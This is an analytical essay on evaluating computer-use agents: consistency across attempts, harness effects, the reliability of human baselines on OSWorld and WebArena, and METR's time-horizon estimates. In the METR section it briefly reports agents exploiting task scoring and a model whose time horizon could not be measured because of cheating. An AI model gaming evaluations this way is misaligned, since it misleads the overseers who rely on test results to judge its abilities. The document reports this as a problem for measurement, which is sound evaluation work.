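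The four attempts were probably not exact repeats. Fu and colleagues wrote 169 original tasks and made four variants of each, which differed in wording and in details such as file names. Their pass@4 and pass^4 figures all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 169, which suggests that they counted the four variants as four attempts. If so, Claude solved all four variants of 99 tasks and none of the variants of 25. It solved 57% of the variants of the remaining 45 tasks, so the wording or the file names may sometimes have affected whether it succeeded.

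GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw had a pass@4 of 82.8%, nearly the same as Claude's, but a pass^4 of only 38.5%. The two models can solve a similar number of tasks, but Claude is much more consistent.

Repeated identical runs on OSWorld show the same pattern. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent S3 with GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten. So on about 42% of the tasks, the same agent with the same instruction succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

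Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made two small models more consistent and a third less so. Clearer instructions helped more reliably. Rewriting each instruction to state what the checker would look for raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts from 45.4% to 57.6%. Part of the inconsistency therefore comes from vague tasks, where an agent has to guess what the user wants and does not always guess the same way.

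### Choosing the best of ten attempts

If an agent succeeds only some of the time, a developer can run it repeatedly and try to pick out a good attempt. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) did this with Agent S3 and GPT-5 in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. The agent averaged 62.6% on OSWorld over ten runs. When a judge model chose the attempt it judged best from the ten at each task, the score rose to 69.9%.

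For each attempt, a model compares screenshots from before and after each action and writes a short account of what changed. The judge then reads all ten accounts and picks one attempt, and only that attempt counts towards the score. The judge is not given the checker's result, so a user could apply this method to real work. If the checker chose the attempt instead, the result would be pass@10.

The choice made a difference on 159 of the 361 tasks, where some attempts succeeded and others failed. The judge picked a successful attempt in 78.4% of these. The extra 7.3 points raised the cost per task from about $0.72 for one attempt to more than $7 for ten, not including the smaller cost of judging them.

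Choosing an attempt for each task is different from running a whole benchmark ten times and publishing the highest score. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the highest of ten would be about 2.3 points above the average by chance. Terminal-Bench 2.0 limits this effect by requiring five attempts at every task, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The benchmark's rules also forbid entrants from changing the time limits or the hardware.

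Splitting a fixed number of steps among several attempts helps only if each attempt has enough steps to finish. When the total was small, a single agent did best. Ten attempts sharing 1,000 steps scored 6.4 points higher than a single agent.

The highest score in the study, 72.6%, came from ten attempts at every task, five by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5, again with a judge. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe this score as surpassing the human baseline of 72.36%, but the margin is smaller than one task out of 361.

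### Which conditions have a human counterpart

A step limit for an agent is roughly equivalent to a time limit for a person, although a person can spend time reading a screen or thinking without taking a step. Tool access is easier to compare. An office worker can usually open a terminal, run a script or search the web, so an agent restricted to mouse and keyboard has a constraint that most people do not.

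A recipe resembles a manual or a colleague's notes, and whether it is a fair aid depends on who the agent is compared with. The students who set the OSWorld baseline were new to the tasks, so a recipe for the exact task would have given an agent help that they lacked. The aid would be fairer in a comparison with experienced workers, who have learned many such recipes on the job.

One person can't make ten fresh attempts at a task, because they would remember the first attempt during the second. The closest equivalent is ten people doing the task separately while a reviewer picks the best result. Repeated attempts also require restoring the computer to its starting state each time, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge. That is easy with a virtual machine, but an agent that tries ten ways of sending an email from a real account may send ten emails. Pass@1 is therefore the agent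 score that best matches a human success rate. Measuring pass^k for people would show whether they are more consistent than agents, but they would have to repeat tasks.

Retrying after a user complains is much closer to ordinary work. In the reliability study, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry a failed task up to five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.2% to 73.2% when it was told only that it had failed, and to 77.4% when a simulated user explained what was wrong. Kimi K2.5 improved from 50.8% to 72.7% with explanations. These gains are probably larger than they would be in real use, since the simulated user could draw on the checker's verdict, while a real user would have to notice the mistake first.

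### The best harness or a standard one

Researchers disagree about whether it is fairer to test models in a standard harness or in each developer's own. The case for a standard harness is that model rankings otherwise partly reflect differences between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the 2 to 4 points that papers often report as a meaningful advance between models.

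Testing each model in the best available harness makes sense because people also work with the tools that suit them, and customers buy the whole system. A standard harness can also favor some models over others. In MacAgentBench, the plain harness favored GPT-5.4, and OpenClaw favored Claude. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compares four models on scientific work in both Claude Code and Codex, and reports that neither harness was consistently better. A model may score low in a standard harness only because the two work badly together, as with the InternVL models in OpenClaw.

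The stronger way to compare models is to run each in several harnesses and repeat the runs, as Liu and Han did. OSWorld's maintainers, Xie and colleagues, use a less demanding method. They run entries under uniform settings and label general models, specialized models and agentic frameworks separately.

The best harness seems fairer for comparing agents with people, because the question is whether any available system can do the work. But the harness should not contain instructions written specifically for the benchmark's tasks, the score should come from single attempts, and the people should also be allowed to use a terminal and the web.

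## Human success rates as a baseline

Claims that agents have overtaken people at desktop work almost always refer to the 72.36% success rate that students achieved on OSWorld. Xie and colleagues measured it for the benchmark's release in 2024 and described the study in two paragraphs and a chart. The result depends on who took part, how the researchers judged their work, and which version of the tasks they attempted.

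### The OSWorld study

The participants were college computer science students who had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks or the applications. They attempted all 369 tasks, and the researchers recorded how long each took and whether the result was correct. The median time was 111.94 seconds, although many tasks took 15 minutes or more.

Xie and colleagues do not report how many students took part, how many attempts the students made at each task, how much they were paid, or whether they had a time limit. They also do not say whether the students could search the web, whether the students knew that some tasks were impossible, or whether the automatic checkers or a person judged their work.

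The human baseline probably consists of one result per task. Each published percentage corresponds to a whole number of completed tasks, and these numbers add up to 267 of 369. Averages over several students per task would rarely give whole numbers.

| Category | Tasks | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 18 | 75.00% |
| Office (spreadsheets, documents, slides) | 117 | 84 | 71.79% |
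| Daily (browser, media player, email) | 78 | 55 | 70.51% |
| Professional (VS Code, GIMP) | 49 | 36 | 73.47% |
| Several applications | 101 | 74 | 73.27% |
| All | 369 | 267 | 72.36% |

The students' success rate was between 70% and 75% in every category. Xie and colleagues contrast this consistency with the agents of 2024, which did far better in some categories than in others. But the students' results varied more between individual applications. They completed 80.85% of the tasks in the slide editor Impress, 61.70% in the spreadsheet program Calc and 46.67% in the email program Thunderbird. The Thunderbird figure is 7 tasks out of 15, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%.

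Success varied more with the time a task took. The students completed 84.91% of the tasks that took up to a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.57% of those that took longer. The slowest group contains 58 of the 102 failures, though Xie and colleagues call the drop a "slight decline". Some of those tasks may have been slow because the student was already stuck, so the figures do not prove that long tasks are harder.

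Nobody has analysed why the students failed. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and invalid tasks. Xie and colleagues mention careless mistakes in repetitive work such as copying and batch editing. They also found that some command-line tasks, such as force-quitting a frozen program, were harder for people than for agents. One task involves combining several email accounts into a single inbox in Thunderbird, a feature that even human users have to hunt for, though somebody who used Thunderbird every day might know where to look. The baseline therefore describes capable newcomers, and experienced office workers could well score higher.

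Epoch AI also argues that ambiguous instructions affect at most 28% of the tasks, because people completed the other 72%. This isn't a strict limit, since a student could have guessed correctly what an ambiguous instruction meant.

### Two human scores for WebArena

WebArena has two human baselines, about ten points apart. In *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of 170 tasks. Students tested by Xie and colleagues completed 88% of 100 tasks.

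The two teams chose their tasks differently. WebArena's developers wrote templates with blanks, such as an instruction to create an account on one site that matches an account on another, and filled in each template several ways to produce different tasks. Zhou and colleagues took one task from each of 170 templates, so every template counted equally. Xie and colleagues say only that they sampled 100 examples. If they sampled at random from all 812 tasks, templates with more tasks would have counted for more.

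Chance may also explain part of the gap. With samples of 100 and 170 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 19 percentage points.

The recorded times don't show which group was better, because Zhou and colleagues report an average (110 seconds) and Xie and colleagues report a median (35.38 seconds). A few very slow tasks can raise an average a great deal while barely moving a median. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers five operating systems, has the same problem, because it divides its average human time by OSWorld's median to conclude that its tasks take 1.8 times as long.

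Zhou and colleagues found that half of the human failures came from fairly small errors, such as giving a travel distance instead of a travel time, or a customer's name without the email address. In the other half, people strayed further from the task. The sample seems to have included seven impossible tasks, and the students recognised all of them.

A human success rate below 100% reflects both faulty tasks and ordinary mistakes on feasible ones, such as forgetting to include an email address. Only a review of the failures can separate the two. *WebATLAS* (2025) misreads the 78% human success rate on WebArena as evidence that many of the tasks cannot be performed.

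The instructions also affected the comparison. Zhou and colleagues gave people nearly the same guidelines as the agents, including advice to stop if a task seemed impossible. With that advice, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. Without it, GPT-4 scored 14.41%, which the paper compares with the human score of 78.24%. Identical instructions would have been formally fairer, but they would have lowered GPT-4's score for a reason that had little to do with using websites.

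*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on the distinction between performance, which a test records, and competence, the underlying ability. The way researchers administer a task can lower performance for people or machines even when their competence is the same. For example, the OSWorld students had to learn unfamiliar software during the test, and one line of advice lowered GPT-4's performance.

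Which WebArena baseline is better depends on the question. *OS-Omni* cites human success rates of 72.36% on desktop tasks and 88% on WebArena to argue that desktop tasks are harder for people than web tasks. The 88% figure is the right one for this argument because Xie and colleagues used the same setup for both benchmarks. With WebArena's own figure of 78.24%, the gap would shrink from almost 16 points to about 6, a difference that could be due to chance. For comparing agents with people on WebArena, the case for 78.24% is stronger because Zhou and colleagues report the number of students, the choice of tasks and the causes of failure.

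### How much people differ

*WordEval* (November 2026), a benchmark of document editing in Microsoft Word, reported separate results for three people who each did the same 642 tasks. The program that scores the agents also scored their documents. The participants passed 81.3%, 88.3% and 78.8% of the tasks. The human baseline in the main results is the average, about 82.8%.

All three participants did the same tasks, so the choice of tasks cannot explain the 9.5-point difference between the best and the worst. The gap was wider on the 96 tasks that combine several edits, where scores ranged from 58.3% to 78.1%. An agent that scored 85% on *WordEval* would beat the average and two of the three participants. Whether it had passed the human baseline would depend on whom the benchmark's developers recruited.

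Familiarity with the test can also affect human scores. In *VisualWebArena* (2024), seven college students completed 88.7% of 230 web tasks that involve images. Several had helped write the benchmark. They received no tasks they had written themselves, but they may still have known the websites and the style of the instructions, unlike the newcomers in the OSWorld study.

The *VisualWebArena* students' mistakes also show that a human baseline can understate what people can do. One student put an item in the shopping cart instead of the wishlist. Some gave up on long searches after five to ten minutes because they assumed the task was impossible. In many shopping tasks, they didn't check every page that might have listed the cheapest product. They would probably have made fewer of these mistakes if they had been spending their own money or been rewarded for accuracy. *VisualWebArena* points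 out that an agent could do better than people on such tasks by being thorough.

### When an agent has passed 72.36%

A success rate from 369 tasks has a margin of error, because a different set of similar tasks would have given a somewhat different result. The usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7236 \times 0.2764}{369}} \approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6 percentage points. The students' success rate on tasks of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 67.8% to 76.9%.

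The agent's score also has a margin of error. An agent that scored 75.0% on the 361 tasks that most evaluators use would lead the students by 2.6 points, but if the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points behind to 9 points ahead. Such a result wouldn't establish that the agent is better or that the two are level.

By the same calculation, an agent needs a score of about 78.6% before its lead over the students is statistically clear. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, 11.1 points above the students, with an interval from about 5 to 17 points. Claude Fable 5 scored higher, at 85.0%. Chance in the choice of tasks cannot plausibly explain either lead.

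This calculation leaves out differences between people. It treats the 369 results as if each were independent of the others, but results from the same student are related, since a student who is good with spreadsheets will do well on many of the tasks. If *m* students share *n* tasks, and their underlying success rates *p* vary with a standard deviation σ, the variance of the baseline is roughly

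$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

More tasks shrink the first term, but only more people can shrink the second. The three *WordEval* participants had a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. If the OSWorld students varied as much, the margin would be about 11 points with one student, 6 with five and 5 with twenty. Three people in a different study are a weak basis for this estimate, but it shows why the missing number of participants matters. Claude Opus 4.8's lead would still be clear if five students had set the baseline, but it would fall just short of the usual threshold if only one had.

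A paired comparison would make better use of the data. The students and the agents worked on largely the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have lowered both scores. A paired test therefore ignores the tasks that both passed or both failed. It counts only the tasks that the agent alone passed, *b*, and those that the person alone passed, *c*:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A *z* above about 2 means the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose an agent passes 277 of the 369 tasks (75.1%) and the students pass 267 (72.4%). If the agent alone passed 12 tasks and the students alone passed 2, *z* is 2.7, and the ten-task lead is fairly convincing. If the agent alone passed 60 and the students alone passed 50, *z* is below 1, and a lead of that size would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

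The agent in the first case can do almost everything the students could and a little more, while the agent in the second fails 50 tasks that a student completed. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which compared people and an agent on 84 tasks in text-based interfaces, warns that similar success rates can hide such differences. People and the agent matched better on effort, as tasks that took people longer also tended to make the agent reason at greater length, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

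The OSWorld paper (Xie et al.) lacks the data needed for the paired test because it reports success rates by category and application, not results for each task. Even with those results, the test would now work only for tasks that haven't changed since 2024.

### A 2024 baseline for repaired tasks

The students attempted the original tasks, before the July 2025 repair. When XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, it reran several agents but took the human success rate of about 72% from the original study. *Desktop-Delta Bench* still used that figure in July 2026, when it described agents scoring above 85% on OSWorld-Verified as "surpassing the human baseline". Neither source gives a human success rate for the repaired tasks.

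If some of the original tasks were faulty, the students' score understates what they could do on sound ones. Let *f* be the share of faulty tasks and *q* the students' success rate on them. Their success rate on the sound tasks is then

$$\frac{0.7236 - fq}{1-f}$$

If 10% of the original tasks were faulty and the students failed all of them, their success rate on the other 90% would be about 80%. If they passed half of the faulty tasks, it would be about 75%. The 10% is only illustrative, because Epoch AI estimated it for the repaired version and the original share was probably higher.

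The adjustment also depends on how the researchers judged the students' work. If they used the automatic checkers, some correct answers would have counted as failures, as happened to agents. If a person judged the results, repairing the checkers would not raise the students' score. Xie and colleagues don't say which method they used. They kept fixing tasks during the human study but don't report whether students repeated the tasks that changed.

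To match Claude Fable 5's 85.0%, the students would have to pass about 47 of the 102 tasks they failed, without losing any they passed. A gain that large is possible because the repair corrected many false rejections and, according to Epoch AI, changed most of the instructions. Clearer instructions could help people as much as agents. But faulty tasks seem unlikely to explain nearly half of the students' failures, especially as some faults remain and some websites have become harder to use. The best agents probably still lead newcomers like these students on the repaired benchmark, but by less than the published 12.6 points.

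Most evaluators skip the eight Google Drive tasks, which creates a smaller mismatch. Without those tasks, the students' score would be between 71.7% and 74.0%, depending on how many of the eight they passed.

### What a baseline should report

Proposed reporting standards would prevent much of this guesswork. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, but its requirements for human baselines apply just as well to computer use. It requires reports to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Reports must also give human performance statistics, explain any differences between the human and AI tests, and describe the test conditions and the resources people could use.

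| Requirement | OSWorld human study |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | Not reported |
| Qualifications | Computer science students with basic software skills, new to the tasks and applications |
| Recruitment | Not reported |
| Performance statistics | Success rates by category, application and time taken, and median time, without a margin of error |
| Differences from the AI test | Agents had 15 steps and 30 minutes per task; limits for people not reported |
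| Resources available | Not reported |

The OSWorld study meets the requirement on qualifications and most of the requirement on statistics, but it omits details about recruitment and time limits. These omissions were defensible in 2024, when the best agent scored 12.24% and the students 72.36%, because such details could not plausibly have accounted for a 60-point gap. They matter much more now that people cite the baseline to decide whether agents or humans are ahead.

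*WordEval* comes closer to good practice. It gave each participant a practice task that did not count, told them which tools they could use, and published each person's score. Because all three participants did every task, readers can separate differences between people from differences between tasks, but three people are too few to represent Word users in general.

The main objection to better baselines is the time they take, which is a serious problem for long tasks. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and 69.6% of the 108 tasks take more than an hour. One person would need well over 75 hours to do them all, and five people would need more than 375 hours in total. The developers had two people complete every task, but used these attempts to find and repair faults, and removed tasks that remained impossible or ambiguous. A success rate from those attempts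 would overstate human ability, because the final tasks were partly selected by whether the testers could do them.

STREAM allows developers to report results without a human baseline, but they should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. For very long tasks, this seems better than giving a rough human figure that later readers will treat as precise.

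For the original OSWorld, the time required is a weak excuse for not having several people attempt every task. Even at an average of five minutes per task, which is probably too high, five students could each do all 369 tasks in a total of about 154 hours, compared with the roughly 1,800 hours it took to build the benchmark. A new study of that size on a frozen version of OSWorld-Verified, with the agents' checkers and a published result for every task, would remove the version mismatch and allow a paired test. It would also show how much the students' results differ.

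### Percent of the human baseline

Some reports divide an agent's score by the human score. In July 2025, XLANG Lab wrote that the best system, which scored 60.76%, had reached "84.4% of human capability". Stanford HAI uses the same method in its chart of many benchmarks, where Claude Opus 4.5's 66.3% on OSWorld appears as about 92%.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed about one in three tasks, so the rescaled figure of 92% is not its success rate. Nor is it necessarily the share that the model completed of the tasks people can do, because the model may have passed some tasks that the students failed. The students were new to the software, so "human capability" is a generous name for their score.

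Dividing an agent's score by the human baseline also carries all of the baseline's uncertainty into the result. If the students' true rate was between 67.8% and 76.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 reached between 86% and 98% of it. On WebArena, the best agent's 74.3% is 95% of one human baseline and 84% of the other.

Scores expressed as a percentage of the human baseline have no common maximum or floor across benchmarks. A perfect score is 138% of the human baseline on OSWorld but 128% on WebArena, using Zhou and colleagues' human success rate. An agent that declared every OSWorld task impossible would reach 11% of the human baseline without attempting any of them. Two lines at the same height on such a chart can therefore leave quite different amounts of room for improvement.

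The ratio is even harder to interpret once agents pass 100%. Claude Fable 5's 85.0% is about 117% of the OSWorld baseline, a lead of 17%, but the students failed almost twice as often as the agent (27.6% of their tasks against 15.0%). It is clearer to report both scores, with the number of tasks and the benchmark version for each.

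## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty

A success rate gives a two-minute task and a two-hour task equal weight. Researchers can instead measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, then look for the length at which agents begin to fail. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls this length the time horizon and publishes estimates for leading models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

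The measure has no maximum, since researchers can add longer tasks as agents improve, and it puts different kinds of work on one scale. But people often misread it. It is based on a person's working time, not the agent's, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short jobs also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

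### Where the human times come from

The most direct method is to time people as they work, as Xie and colleagues did with students doing OSWorld tasks. This is expensive for long tasks, and it produces no completion time if everyone fails.

Asking an expert to estimate how long a task takes is much cheaper than measuring it. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used estimated times for the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Terminal-Bench's developers also give expert estimates. An estimate depends on the worker the expert has in mind, because someone who already knows the code needs much less time than a newcomer.

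Competitions supply a third kind of human time, such as Cybench's first solve times, which record only the fastest team. Suppose a challenge took the winning team 20 minutes but would take a typical professional two hours. An agent that solves half of such challenges has a time horizon of 20 minutes if measured by first solve times and two hours if measured by professionals' times. Time horizons are therefore comparable only if researchers obtained the human times in a similar way.

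*BRIDGE* (2026) examines whether researchers could predict human times from AI models' results, so that each new benchmark would not need its own human study. Such predictions could fill in missing human times, but they are weak evidence of how agents compare with people because they depend on the models' own results.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's original study used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They came from HCAST (mostly software tasks), RE-Bench (long research engineering tasks) and SWAA (66 new short tasks). The shortest take a person about a second. A task at the other extreme is to write a payment-processing program that must match transactions across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. According to Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, the specification is 3,000 words long and experts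 took an average of almost 24 hours to write the program.

METR hires professionals to attempt most tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can.

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If two people finish a task in two and eight hours, its length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. A third person who gave up after ten hours would not change that figure. Where METR has no reliable completion times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks of the task.

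Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight agent runs per task in the original study, and METR now uses six. METR staff also look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring, and change the result where necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half whatever the value of *b*. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which an agent reaches any other success rate *p*:

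$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/b}$$

An agent with a time horizon of 120 minutes and *b* = 1 would succeed 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks, since (1 − 0.8)/0.8 is one quarter. It would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 13 minutes and 20% of the time on eight-hour tasks. With a steeper curve, *b* = 2, it would succeed 80% of the time on 60-minute tasks. In METR's original study, the 80% horizons were about five times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* of roughly 0.86.

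The choice of curve matters more the further a task's length is from the horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the possibility that success halves with each additional fixed amount of human time, as in radioactive decay. With the same 120-minute horizon, the 80% length would be about 39 minutes instead of 30, but success on eight-hour tasks would be only about 6%.

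A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

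### From 50 minutes to a working week

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

METR (2026) revised the method in January, enlarging the task set and moving to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. It made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the harness. Most new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, and a trend combining old and new estimates had a doubling time of 196 days.

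In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% error is small compared with repeated doublings, but it could easily reverse the order of two models released in the same month.

The following estimates come from several editions of the task set, so small differences between them mean little.

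| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 to 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 hours (95% interval: 8.5 to 55 hours) |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, except the lower GPT-5 figure, which comes from METR. The Claude Mythos Preview estimate comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

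The newest result comes from METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a factor of about 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days.

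### Too few long tasks

METR can estimate a horizon well only if the agent solves some tasks and fails some longer ones. By early 2026, the suite was running short of tasks that the best agents failed. Only five of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Five tasks give only a very imprecise estimate of a success rate. If an agent solved three of them, its rate would be 60%, but the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 95%. The agent's horizon could then be well below 16 hours or far above it. This is why the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than five times the estimate. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

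METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more. The other 26 times were estimates, and an error in an estimate shifts the agent's time horizon even if the agent's results are accurate.

METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that it needed to build much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added some, along with more open-ended ones. The human completion times for the longest additions are estimates, so the latest figures probably depend even more on expert judgement, and "a working week" is not a directly timed result.

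Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to estimate. In June 2026, METR could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert attributes this to cheating by the model. Because there are so few long tasks, counting a few suspect attempts as successes rather than failures can change the estimate a lot.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50% success standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the suite still leaves plenty of room for improvement if the standard is 80% or 95%. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours at 80% success, a quarter of its 16-hour horizon at 50%.

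METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99% horizon. With *b* = 1, a 16-hour horizon would imply 99% success only on tasks that take humans about ten minutes. If even 2% of the tasks were broken, 99% success would be unreachable. METR therefore has good reason not to publish a 99% figure, but Marcus is right that a 50% horizon does not show what an agent can do reliably.

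### Does human time predict what agents find hard?

METR's method assumes that tasks become steadily harder for agents as they take people longer. William Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), replacing the assumption with a flexible curve that let the data determine how difficulty changes with human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do a 3-minute task is therefore close to doing a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more progress, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases.

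A run of equal doublings may therefore not represent equal improvements in the models. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic curve makes a straight-line trend almost inevitable as accuracy rises, and that developers can train on the kinds of task in the suite. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. This supports an exponential trend in METR's horizons, but cannot rule out that training on similar tasks raised them.

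Individual tasks can also be easy for people and hard for agents, or the reverse. Epoch AI cites OSWorld, where the best systems at the time scored a little over 40% on tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. It also notes that AI models can quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

### Time horizons on desktop and web tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other kinds of work, including computer use and self-driving. Many benchmarks do not publish a result and a human time for every task, so METR developed a way to estimate horizons from less detailed data.

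As of March 2025, time horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes in domains such as software, but about 50 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena. A time horizon measured on typed commands therefore does not apply to a graphical interface. An agent that could write a program that takes a person an hour might fail half the time at changing a setting that takes a person a minute or two.

Growth rates varied less across domains than the horizons themselves. In the software-like domains, horizons doubled every two to six months, and METR describes the growth elsewhere as similarly exponential. If two horizons differ 50-fold and both double every four months, the ratio between them stays the same, and the shorter one reaches any given length a little under two years after the longer one.

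That comparison is now old, and OSWorld's tasks are now too short to be much use for repeating it. If Claude Fable 5's 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified were its success rate on a task of median length, its time horizon would be about 11 minutes, assuming *b* = 1. But if faulty checkers caused most of the remaining failures, which is possible given Epoch AI's audit, its true horizon could be many hours with the same score.

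OSWorld 2.0 is a better guide because its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% suggests that its time horizon on desktop tasks is more than an hour and a half, if the score counts only finished tasks. In that case, agents' desktop horizons grew from minutes to hours in about 18 months. Their software horizons also grew quickly over that period, so this does not show that the gap between the two has closed.

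### Workers without an employee's context

METR's contractors see each task for the first time, whereas an employee usually knows the code, the customers and the earlier decisions. Naam reports that METR's task lengths may be up to ten times as long as a specialist needs. At the upper limit, a specialist would finish a two-hour task in 12 minutes.

METR agrees that its times are probably too long for experts, and recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. It also argues that the comparison is fair in one respect, because the agents lack the same context. This makes the times useful for deciding whether to give a self-contained job to an agent or an outside contractor, but less useful to a company deciding whether an agent could replace someone who has worked there for five years.

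Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the people METR timed a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's description of them emphasizes graduates of leading universities, which suggests that they are faster than typical programmers. That would make the task lengths too short for an average worker, whereas missing context makes them too long, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

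### Leaving out failed human attempts

An agent's failures lower its time horizon, but METR drops people's failures before calculating how long a task takes. On a hard task, the people who finish are likely to be the faster and better ones, so the recorded time is shorter than most people would need.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published by ErnestScribbler on November 29, 2026, found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours. METR's practice of leaving out failed attempts therefore makes agents look somewhat weaker.

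METR also treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from only one or two people. Including that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A larger risk is that all the times are wrong in the same direction. If METR had happened to hire people who were slower or faster than typical by the usual difference between two workers, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes could then be anywhere from about one hour to more than five.

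The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are. Recent progress would then be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

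### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be checked automatically. Witkin considers them so contrived that we can learn almost nothing from the results about the automation of jobs, and cites METR's own list of differences from real work. None of the tasks involve coordinating with other people or agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize a single mistake.

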